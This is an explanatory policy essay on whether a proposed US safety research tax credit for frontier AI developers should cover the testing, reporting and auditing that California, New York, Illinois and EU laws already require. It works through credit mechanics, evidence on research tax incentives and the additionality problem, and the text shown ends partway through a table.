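# Should AI safety work required by law earn a safety research tax credit?

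## What is a safety research credit, and what safety work does the law already require?

A safety research credit reduces a company's tax bill by a set share of what the company spends on making artificial intelligence (AI) safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group, proposed a version in March 2025, and the law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama published another in 2026. Both object that AI companies spend far more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. A credit would lower the cost of safety work and let companies decide how much to do.

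The law already requires some safety work. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow those plans and report on the results. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce the risks they find. Under a safety research credit, a company could therefore run a test that the law requires and claim a quarter of the cost as a tax credit.

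The question is whether a safety research tax credit should cover mandated work, meaning the risk assessment, testing, documentation, reporting or auditing that a law requires of the company claiming the credit. Beyond-compliance work is work that goes further than any law requires of that company.

### How a credit differs from a deduction

The United States taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. A deduction lowers a company's taxable profit, while a credit lowers the tax itself. If a company spends $10 million on safety research, deducting that amount saves it 21 percent of $10 million, or $2.1 million. A 25 percent credit on the same spending lowers its tax by $2.5 million.

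The two figures look close, but the deduction's value rises and falls with the tax rate, while the credit is worth whatever share of the spending the legislature chooses. The legislature can also reserve the credit for one kind of spending.

Companies in the United States can mostly claim the deduction already. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), the research deduction dates to 1954, and there are also two credits, a general one for research and a special one for drugs against rare diseases. Tax incentives for research saved companies more than $100 billion in 2021. A safety research credit would add to these, so its effect on the cost of research depends on how Congress lets companies combine them. If the company in the example keeps both benefits in full, its $10 million of research costs $5.4 million after tax. If it must first subtract the credit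 from the amount it deducts, the deduction saves only about $1.6 million and the research costs about $5.9 million.

Every credit also needs a definition of qualifying spending, the costs a company can claim. A narrow definition might cover only the salaries of researchers working on a new method, while a broad one might also cover routine tests, the computing time they use and the staff who write up the results. Much of the dispute over mandated work is about how broad this definition should be.

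A company without profits owes no income tax, so an ordinary credit gives it nothing that year, though the rules may let it save the credit for a later profitable year. With a refundable credit, the Treasury pays the company any amount left over after the credit cancels its tax. If a developer owes $1 million in tax and has a $2.5 million credit, either kind of credit cancels the tax, but only a refundable one pays the developer the remaining $1.5 million. Congress could also make the credit transferable, so that the developer could sell it to a company that owes tax.

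The Schaeffer Center, a policy research centre at the University of Southern California, has warned that innovative startups, which are often unprofitable in their early years, may gain little from ordinary corporate tax incentives. The warning also applies to large AI developers that lose money. The American state laws apply to the largest developers by revenue, regardless of profit, so a developer with $5 billion in sales and $7 billion in costs would have to meet every legal duty but could get no immediate benefit from a nonrefundable credit.

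### Two proposals for the United States

In March 2025, Axios (2025) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation would press Republicans to include its proposed credit in the budget reconciliation package, the tax and spending legislation then in preparation. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short memo from the group, sets out the terms, and an article by Iskandar Haykel on the group's website explains the reasoning.

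The case for a credit rests on a positive externality, which is a benefit that goes to people other than the one who pays for it. When a developer works out how to keep a model under control, the public and rival developers benefit, but the developer that paid for the research may see little return. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* uses OpenAI as an example. In 2023 the company promised 20 percent of its computing power to a new team working on severe risks from AI, and less than a year later it disbanded the team. A credit would let a developer recover part of the value that its research creates for others.

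The group proposed a 25 percent credit for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. The credit would cover spending on eight areas of research: security against attack and theft, alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values), transparency, governance, data privacy, safety (robustness and fail-safes), fairness, and collaboration between people and AI. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more in these areas than it did the year before and publish its findings, redacted where necessary for security. It would also have to maintain a public safety framework, a document that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, with advice from agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The credit would expire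 after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

Haykel's worked example does not match the 25 percent credit rate. In the example, a hypothetical developer, Matrix, earns $1 billion before tax and has $40 million of qualifying safety spending. Haykel takes 25 percent of that spending, $10 million, and calls it the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. Exempting income has the same effect as a deduction. At a 21 percent tax rate, Matrix would owe $210 million without any incentive. If $10 million of income is exempt, it would owe $207.9 million, a saving of $2.1 million, or 5.25 percent of its safety spending. A true credit of $10 million would reduce the tax to $200 million.

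Haykel offers the exemption as one way of applying the credit, and the memo refers only to a 25 percent tax credit, so the group probably meant a true credit. But a legislator who copied the exemption into a bill would enact something far weaker.

The condition on the previous year's spending is also ambiguous. Haykel writes that it ensures the credit rewards new investment rather than subsidising existing investment. In the Matrix example, however, the 25 percent applies to the entire $40 million, so a developer that exceeds last year's total earns the credit on all of its spending. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, spending $1 million more would earn it a $10 million credit, mostly for research it was already doing. A credit on the increase alone would be $250,000.

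Neither the memo nor Haykel's explanation contains a rule for work that a law requires. The spending condition does not separate required work from voluntary work, because it compares spending from one year to the next regardless of why it rose. A developer whose costs rose because of a new statute would meet the condition as easily as one that voluntarily hired twenty more researchers.

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the SMU Law Review, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would go further in using the tax system. They estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making their systems more powerful as on safety. They attribute this imbalance to companies keeping the profits from powerful systems while the public bears the worst of the possible accidents. Ordinary regulation could correct this, but they consider it largely unachievable in Washington, where policymakers fear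 that it would hold back American firms but not Chinese ones. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable. Their plan includes a credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a mechanism that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers and puts the money into public safety work.

Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, gives more detail on the credit in his review of a 2025 draft of the article. The draft tied the credit to spending that a company could verify, such as staff training in secure design, alignment research, testing against adversarial attacks, and interpretability research, which tries to show how a model reaches its outputs. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accepted that nobody yet has good measures of safety investment. They preferred to start with broad categories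 and refine them later, arguing that waiting for perfect measures would favour companies that neglect safety in the meantime.

Arbel (2026) restates the case for a wider audience in *Catalytic Regulation*, arguing that big AI companies already have enough money for safety. The credit is meant to change how they use it, when a research director decides where to assign the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. It is modeled on the tax credit for rare-disease drugs, which was aimed at well-funded pharmaceutical companies. Arbel concedes that companies might pass off ordinary product development as safety research, and proposes audits and formal attestations to address this.

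Neither the article's abstract nor Arbel's essay addresses whether legally required work would earn the credit, and their contents can support either answer. If the aim is to influence what a research director chooses to do next, a legally required test is a poor target because the director has to run it anyway. But the draft listed testing against adversarial attacks as creditable spending, and the EU now expects the biggest developers to do that testing.

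The gap is easier to understand given when the two professors were writing. Arbel describes a "regulatory drought" and treats incentives as a tool to use while mandates are politically unavailable. Regulators would learn from the research what to require later. By the time the essay appeared, in April 2026, California's law had been in force for nearly four months and New York had enacted its own.

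### What the laws require, and from when

The other states based their laws on California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the act, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

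The table compares California's duties with those in the other laws. It draws on the comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, and takes the postponed European dates from Cooley, a law firm.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers; lighter duties for frontier developers with less revenue | Publish and follow a framework; summarise risk assessments with each new model; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use; report critical incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
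| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, with some exceptions | Evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the models; report serious incidents | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
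| EU high-risk rules, with dates from Regulation 2026/1744 | Companies that supply or use AI in sensitive fields such as hiring, education and credit, or as a safety component in regulated products | Show conformity with the rules; keep documentation; monitor systems after sale | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in products |

SB 53 is formally a transparency law, but it requires safety work as well as paperwork. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI legislation, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. A developer must then follow its framework. If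 the framework promises a test for biological weapons knowledge before each release, skipping the test breaks the law and exposes the company to a civil penalty of up to $1 million. METR similarly concludes that the Illinois act makes the risk assessments in developers' frameworks compulsory, because developers must publish the results.

California's SB 53 creates a self-set duty, a legal duty whose content the company writes itself. The statute does not fix how many tests a developer must run or how hard the tests must be, so two developers can owe quite different amounts of work.

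New York and Illinois kept this structure. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, reported that the New York bill moved towards California's after pressure from the technology industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and charges large developers a share of the cost of running the scheme. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting requirements, so mandated work may grow without another vote in the legislature.

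Illinois went further than both with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework rules, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

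METR stresses that this is an audit of procedure. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, and the act does not direct the auditor to judge whether the models are safe. A tax inspector could identify the audit at once, because the law plainly requires it and it is invoiced separately, but it is hard to call it research.

Few of the likely claimants could avoid these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as a national compliance standard in practice, because developers of advanced models operate nationwide. DLA Piper (2026) takes much the same view. The mandates mostly cover the companies with the largest safety budgets, and therefore the largest potential credits.

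Europe's rules regulate the technical work more closely. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which in most cases means models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can meet its duties by following the Code of Practice, a detailed guide that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies by other adequate means. The Code is optional, but a company that refuses to sign it still has the same legal duties and must do comparable work to meet them.

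Much of the work the Code describes would count as research in any laboratory. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories promise cutting-edge evaluations of what their models can do and how they tend to behave. The suggested methods include adversarial testing, simulations, studies of how much a model adds to what a person could do alone, and work with "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. Signatories must estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, and hold the model back or add safeguards if it is not. METR adds that signatories should bring in outside evaluators for new frontier models, unless a model is similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one. It recommends no fixed budget for this work. The Code's standard is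 "adequate" computing power, staff and access, with at least twenty business days before release as a guide.

A requirement to be "adequate" has no clear endpoint, and neither does the promise to keep a safety framework "state-of-the-art", because the state of the art changes whenever someone publishes a better method. The law defines these open-ended duties by a standard rather than a list of tasks. A developer that invents a stronger test and applies it to its own model may therefore be doing more than the law requires or only what it requires.

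The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect in July 2026, kept those dates but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, by 16 months for stand-alone uses such as hiring software and by 12 months for AI inside regulated products. Cooley attributes the delay to missing technical standards, without which companies could not show that they complied.

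The high-risk rules apply to a different set of companies, including makers of recruitment tools, medical devices and credit-scoring software that have never trained a frontier model. Americans for Responsible Innovation would limit its proposed credit to frontier model developers, so these companies could not claim it even for work the law requires. A credit with wider eligibility would extend to these companies and their compliance costs.

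The American part of the list could still change. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it, and Arbel notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for curbs on state regulation. California and New York also let a state agency accept a federal incident-reporting scheme in place of their own, while Illinois, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, would accept only a federal standard with outside audits at least as rigorous as its own. If Congress overrode the state acts without replacing them, a developer's framework would become voluntary again under American law. Even if the developer kept running the same tests, they would then count as beyond-compliance work, except where Europe still required them.

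### Where the credit and the duties meet

The government that pays for a credit may not be the one that requires the safety work. Both American proposals are for federal tax credits, while the legal duties come from three states and the European Union. If a federal credit had no rule on legally required work, the US Treasury would pay part of the cost of complying with state and EU laws.

The proposals' categories are broad, so much of the qualifying spending could be on work the law already requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation listed the development of oversight frameworks and risk management practices under governance, which is close to what SB 53 requires. Its security category covers protection against unauthorised access, and the states require developers to set out and follow practices for guarding model weights. Robustness testing could fall under both the safety category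 and the EU's Code. Other work on the list is mostly not required by statute. For example, no state act requires a company to do basic research on alignment, or to find a new way of reading a model's internal workings, unless the company has promised to do so in its own framework.

Suppose that $15 million of Matrix's $40 million in safety spending goes on tests, security measures and reports that its framework or the EU's rules require. Under a true 25 percent credit, $3.75 million of its $10 million benefit would pay for mandated work. Suppose the Illinois audit rule then raises Matrix's spending to $43 million, while its voluntary research stays the same. If the IRS accepted the new costs as governance work, Matrix would have exceeded its previous year's total and would collect $10.75 million.

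The overlap is clearest in the public safety framework. When Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote its memo in March 2025, publishing one was voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already published theirs, and Haykel thought the practice might be spreading through the industry. Making publication a condition of the credit gave other developers a reason to do the same and gave the public something in return for its money. The memo called the framework a Responsible Scaling Policy and Haykel called it a Preparedness Framework, but both had risk assessment, security, and a plan for responding to incidents at their core.

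Six months later California enacted SB 53. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and it made them compulsory because not every developer was reporting consistently or in enough detail. The law addresses catastrophic risk, so it leaves out the commitments on ethics and on bias or the fair treatment of users that the group also wanted. But since 1 January 2026 a large frontier developer has had to publish its plans for risk assessment, security and incident response, and to run the tests those plans promise, whether or not anyone offers it a credit.

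## Does paying for required work produce any extra safety?

A subsidy has additionality to the extent that it causes work that nobody would have done without it. Spending that a company would have made anyway is inframarginal, and subsidising it changes only who pays. The case against crediting mandated work is that all of it is inframarginal. If California requires a developer to test a model before release, and the developer complies, the test happens with or without a credit. The credit only moves part of the cost from the developer's shareholders to taxpayers.

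On this argument, extra safety is not a reason to share the cost of required work, though there may be others, such as fairness to the company.

### What a credit buys in a simple case

In a hypothetical example, the law requires a developer to spend $40 million a year on safety work, and the developer chooses to spend another $60 million. Congress then introduces a 20 percent credit. A dollar of voluntary safety work now costs the developer 80 cents, so it does 20 percent more, raising its voluntary spending by $12 million to $72 million. Its required spending stays at $40 million because the law fixes the amount.

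If the credit excludes mandated work, it costs the Treasury $14.4 million (20 percent of $72 million) and produces $12 million of additional safety work, so each extra dollar of work costs $1.20. Including mandated work raises the Treasury's cost to $22.4 million (20 percent of $112 million) for the same $12 million of additional work, or $1.87 per extra dollar.

The amount of extra work is the same because the next voluntary dollar costs the developer 80 cents under either rule. The developer receives the additional $8 million whatever it decides about its next project, so the money gives it no reason to change that decision. Shareholders gain the $8 million, but the government can no longer use it for anything else. If Congress spent the full $22.4 million on a credit for voluntary work alone, it could set the rate at about 29 percent. On the same assumptions, the developer would then add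 $17.4 million of safety work instead of $12 million.

The example can be put more generally. Let *M* be the mandated spending, *V* the voluntary spending before the credit, *c* the credit rate, and *e* the percentage by which voluntary spending rises for each 1 percent cut in its price. The cost to the Treasury of each extra dollar of safety work is then:

- 1/*e* + *c* if the credit excludes mandated work
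- 1/*e* + *c* + *M*/(*eV*) if it includes mandated work

The last term is the cost of including mandated work. In the example it is 40/60, or 67 cents, regardless of the credit rate. The term is small where the law requires little. If only $10 million of the developer's $100 million were mandated, it would be 11 cents. It grows as legislators make voluntary work compulsory. If a new law raised the mandated amount from $40 million to $60 million, an inclusive credit would cost $2.70 per extra dollar, while one limited to voluntary work would still cost $1.20. California may be moving in this direction. In November 2026 its governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

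All of this assumes that the developer complies fully, that the law fixes how much work it owes, and that voluntary spending rises in proportion to the price cut. If compliance is incomplete or the duty is vague, a credit might lead the developer to do required work it would otherwise not have done. The size of the voluntary response affects only how much extra work the credit produces.

The example also assumes that the developer spends none of the $8 million on safety. The cost would fall back to $1.20 per extra dollar only if the developer put the whole $8 million into further safety work. That might happen if managers gave the safety team a fixed budget and let it keep whatever the credit returned, or if the developer was short of cash and had good safety projects waiting. But the memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation includes no requirement to use the money this way, and the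 developer could instead buy chips to train a larger model.

Excluding mandated work also leaves much of the waste in place. Of the $22.4 million, $8 million pays for mandated work, $12 million for voluntary work the developer was already doing, and only $2.4 million for new work. A regulatory surplus test, which credits only work that exceeds existing legal requirements, removes the $8 million but leaves the $12 million. Its practical advantage is that an official can look up what a law requires, at least where the duty is definite, whereas nobody can look up what a company would have done without the credit.

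### How much extra research do credits produce?

Since creating the general research credit in 1981, Congress has tried to avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. The regular version pays 20 percent of a company's research spending above a base amount, a rough estimate of what the company would have spent without the credit. But the base cannot be less than half of current spending. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), estimates that 98 percent of corporations are held to this minimum. For them, the credit is effectively a flat 10 percent of all their research spending, including what they would have spent anyway. A simpler alternative has a 14 percent rate, but spending more this year raises a company's base for the next three years, which cuts the real incentive to about 8 percent. The average effective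 rate across both versions is 8.2 percent, and the report concludes that the credit targets new research no better than a flat credit would.

The credit does seem to increase research. The Congressional Research Service starts with the user cost of research, which is the yearly cost of holding a research investment, including the return investors require, tax, and the value the investment loses as it ages. The credit lowers this cost by 8.6 percent compared with an immediate deduction alone. The effect on spending depends on the elasticity (*e* in the formula above), which is the percentage change in research for each 1 percent change in its cost. Older studies put the elasticity at around 1, which implies an 8.6 percent increase in research. Recent studies put it between 2 and 4, which implies an increase of 17 to 34 percent.

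These estimates are less firm than the range suggests. Among the recent studies the Congressional Research Service cites, Rao found an elasticity of 2 for the American credit in its first decade, and Chang found 2.8 to 3.8 by comparing states with different research incentives. Thomson found only 0.5 in the short run but about 4 in the long run, and was less sure of the long-run figure.

The best causal evidence comes from Britain. In 2008 the government doubled the size limit for its more generous research tax relief, from €43 million to €86 million in assets. Companies under the new limit could deduct an extra 75 percent of their research spending from taxable profit, while larger ones could deduct an extra 30 percent. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation* (2022), compared companies whose 2007 assets were just below €86 million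 with companies just above it. The two groups were otherwise similar, and no other government programme used that limit, so a later difference between them probably came from the tax relief.

From 2009 to 2011, the companies just below the limit spent £63,387 a year more on research than those just above it, compared with an average of about £74,000 before the change. Patents rose too, with no sign that their quality fell, so the companies had not simply relabelled existing costs as research. The implied elasticity is about 4.1, though the data rule out only values below 1.4. The British scheme produced an estimated $2 of private research for each $1 of tax revenue it cost.

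That would be an excellent return on a safety research credit, but the companies studied were unlike OpenAI or Google. In the published version of the study, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues attribute the large effects to companies that had trouble raising money. The effect on patents was clear only in industries where companies tended to hold little cash. The researchers warn against applying the results to companies of every size.

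The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, analysed confidential company data from 21 countries in *The impact of R&D tax incentives* (2023). On average, each extra dollar of tax support was associated with $1.40 of extra research. The figure was $1.60 for small companies, $1.40 for medium-sized ones and only $0.40 for large ones. Governments therefore gave up $2.50 in tax for each extra dollar of research by a large company.

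The table applies these estimates to the invented developer, which still spends $40 million on mandated safety work and $60 million on voluntary safety work, and receives a 20 percent credit.

| Assumed response | Extra safety work | Cost per extra dollar, mandated work excluded | Cost per extra dollar, mandated work included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.43, which matches the OECD ratio for large companies | $5.2 million | $2.50 | $4.03 |
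| Elasticity of 1, as in older studies | $12 million | $1.20 | $1.87 |
| Elasticity of 2, the low end of recent studies | $24 million | $0.70 | $1.03 |
| Elasticity of 4, the high end | $48 million | $0.45 | $0.62 |

If developers respond strongly to the credit, it is fairly cheap even when it covers mandated work, and a legislator might accept some waste in exchange for simpler rules. If they respond weakly, covering mandated work adds more than $1.50 to the cost of each extra dollar of safety spending.

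The weak response seems more likely for the companies that SB 53 covers, all of which had revenue above $500 million. But the OECD analysis attributes the difference between small and large companies to how much research they already do, not to their size. A developer with a very large research budget may have a small safety budget, so its safety spending could respond more like a small company's. Nobody has measured this, because no country has yet tried a credit for AI safety research.

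The OECD found that tax incentives had more than three times as much effect on experimental development, the late stage of turning knowledge into products, as on basic and applied research, and that the gap was widest among large companies. Much of the safety work that no law requires, such as basic research on alignment, is closer to the kind of research that responds least to tax incentives. A credit limited to such voluntary work might therefore produce less extra research than the British results suggest, although extending it to mandated tests would not help.

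Research spending can also rise without a matching rise in the work done. Pay made up 70 percent of the costs that companies claimed under the American credit in 2014, and the Congressional Research Service warns that some of the benefit may go into higher salaries for the same work. This is more likely if few people are qualified to do safety research and the same handful of companies compete to hire them. Companies may also relabel other costs as research. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a study of Chinese companies in which relabelling accounted for about 30 percent of the additional research reported.

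A credit that costs the government $1.87 for each extra dollar of safety work could still be worth having. The Congressional Research Service reports that research in general usually returns two to four times as much to society as to the company that pays for it, and the ratio might be higher for safety research. But there seems to be little reason for the government to pay $1.87 when the same work is available for $1.20.

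### Were companies already doing the work?

A developer may have been running the mandated tests for years before any legislature required them. In that case, the law isn't the reason the work happens, and the developer would have done it without a credit. A credit would therefore have been a poor way to buy the work even before the law.

If the developer's $40 million of mandated work had all been voluntary until the law passed, an earlier 20 percent credit might have led it to expand that work by $8 million, to $48 million. The credit would then have cost $9.6 million, more than the extra work itself, because $8 million of it would have paid for work the developer was already doing.

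There is good evidence that developers were doing much of the work required by American state laws before those laws passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares six state bills with the EU's Code of Practice, a proposal from Anthropic and an international set of voluntary commitments. All of them centre on a published safety framework, and leading developers were already doing much of the work involved. The report finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

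Companies object most to duties that would make them do something new, so the duties that survive tend to be ones they already perform. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and legislators left that duty out of SB 53. They added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. The main exception among the three acts is Illinois's compulsory audit, which probably does cause new work.

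Anthropic said much the same about itself. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. After the act passed, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and described much of the content as an evolution of what it had done for years. Companies like to appear ahead of the law, so these statements need some discounting. Still, Anthropic would find them awkward to explain if it later claimed a credit on the grounds that SB 53 had imposed large new costs.

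Evidence on the European rules is more mixed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) searches the public documents of more than a dozen companies for precedents for each measure in the third draft of the Code. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures, so most of the draft was familiar to the industry.

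However, these are only five of more than a dozen companies, and the rest may not have done the work. A relevant passage is also weaker evidence than a completed test, and the researchers say they were not judging legal compliance. A company might write that it evaluates models for biological risks and still do far less than the Code expects.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) takes the opposite view of the final Code, describing its safety chapter as a minimum standard that "goes far beyond current industry practices". The Code requires developers to assess four risks every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept. According to CSET, almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk, and fewer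 than half of the companies in one review reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a detailed assessment by the safety organisation SaferAI, supports this. It scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The scores measure what companies promised, so their actual work could be better or worse.

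Lily Stelling led both the Oxford and the SaferAI work, and their results are compatible. The Oxford team often found that some companies had a precedent for a given measure, while the SaferAI team assessed how complete and specific each company's commitments were and usually found them lacking. A law can therefore require kinds of work already done in the industry and still demand much more than most companies were doing.

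SB 53 mostly required Anthropic to do what it already did, while a developer with a thin framework may have had to start new work because of the act or the Code. A credit for the required work adds nothing in either case, as long as the developer obeys the law, because Anthropic would do the work anyway and the other developer has to do it. A credit introduced before the laws might have persuaded the second developer to start.

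Earlier practice is also an imperfect guide to what companies would do now without the laws, because some of it was a response to governments. The 12 companies in the SaferAI assessment published their frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where governments had sought safety commitments from the industry. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, from November of that year, notes that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, when the European duties were about to begin and California was debating SB 53. Some developers may have been preparing for these rules.

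Voluntary work can shrink, too. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes companies' record on earlier voluntary promises as uneven. Anthropic argued for SB 53 partly for this reason, warning that competition could give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety programmes. If that is right, each year more of the work will happen because of the law, even where the law required nothing new at first. A developer that would have dropped a test in 2027 will keep running it because SB 53 requires it. A tax credit for a fifth of the test's cost would add safety only if the developer would otherwise have broken the law.

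## What changes when the duty is vague, written by the company, or weakly enforced?

The case against crediting mandated work rests on the assumption that the law sets how much work a developer owes and that the developer does it. That assumption fits a duty to file a form by a deadline, but it fits a duty to test a model less well, because a developer can test carefully or carelessly and claim compliance either way. If a credit leads the developer to test carefully, the public gets safety work it would otherwise have missed, even though the law already required a test.

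This is the main reply to the additionality argument. How strong it is depends on how many duties leave companies a real choice about the quality of their safety work, and on whether cost is what keeps that quality low.

### Which duties leave a choice?

A few duties are fixed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. With every new model, it must also publish the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few similar facts. Spending more on these tasks would add little, so the additionality argument applies to them almost in full. The exception is incident reporting, because the 15 days start when the developer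 discovers the incident. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and owe fewer reports.

SB 53's central duty is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework whose commitments the developer sets itself. The framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, so a developer might satisfy the act on outside testing by writing that it brings in third parties when it considers them useful. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds, and it can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and justifies it. It can also send its summaries of risks from internal use on "another reasonable schedule" of its choosing instead of quarterly.

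The European duties are mostly open-ended. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with methods "reflecting the state of the art" and to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Code's standard of "adequate" computing power, staff and access is just as loose, and all three affect what a test can find. A model that fails a hacking task once may succeed if the testers have enough computing power for a hundred attempts. Skilled staff can draw out abilities that a standard set of questions misses. An outside evaluator who can use only the public version, with its safeguards on, learns little about what the model could do without them.

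Legislators had a reason to write the American laws loosely. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that detailed rules would fall behind the technology and that mandatory transparency is a better place to start. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims.

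Suppose two developers promise in their frameworks to run a "rigorous" test of whether their models can help with cyberattacks. One runs a standard benchmark for two days, while the other hires professional hackers for a month. A 25 percent credit makes the longer test cheaper, so some developers that would have stopped after two days may test more thoroughly. The earlier calculation held mandated spending constant, but when the duty is this vague, mandated spending responds to price as voluntary spending does.

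The law may not require the additional work at all. If two days of benchmarking satisfies the law, the rest of the month's work is voluntary, and a credit that excludes mandated work could still cover it. If two days is a breach, the credit pays the developer to obey the law. Often nobody will know which is true until a court decides. The reply is therefore strongest against a rule that refuses credit for everything a framework mentions. It is weaker against a rule that excludes only the legal minimum, though somebody would have to work out what that minimum is.

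### When would a credit change the decision?

Let *K* be the extra cost of doing the thorough version of a test instead of the thin one, and *c* the credit rate. Let *F* be the fine for doing the thin version and *p* the chance that the developer has to pay it. Finally, let *R* be the value, in dollars, that the developer puts on its reputation and on safety itself. It does the thorough version when:

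*K*(1 − *c*) < *pF* + *R*

The chance *p* depends on the regulator noticing the thin test, bringing a case, and convincing a court that the test breached the law. A vague duty makes the last step harder. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance but exempts reasonable ones made in good faith, so a developer that honestly overrates its own testing has a defence.

The value *R* includes keeping customers and staff, avoiding lawsuits after an accident, and satisfying managers' own wish to avoid a disaster. Some of these motives work only if outsiders can see how good the testing was. Late amendments to SB 53 took risk assessments of internally used models out of public view, leaving only confidential summaries for the state, according to a California Legislature analysis. A poor assessment of an internal model is therefore less likely to embarrass anyone.

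In a hypothetical case, the thorough version of the required work costs a developer $2.5 million more than the thin version, and doing the thin version carries a 30 percent chance of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. The expected fine is $300,000, so without a credit, the developer's other motives must be worth more than $2.2 million before it does the thorough version. A 25 percent credit cuts the extra cost to $1.875 million, which lowers that threshold to about $1.6 million.

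A legislature could instead raise the fine, or fund more investigators so that the developer is more likely to have to pay it. The table compares these options, leaving aside the ordinary deduction for research.

| Policy | Extra cost to the developer | Expected fine | What other motives must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, $1 million fine, 30 percent chance | $2.5 million | $0.3 million | $2.2 million |
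| 25 percent credit | $1.875 million | $0.3 million | About $1.6 million |
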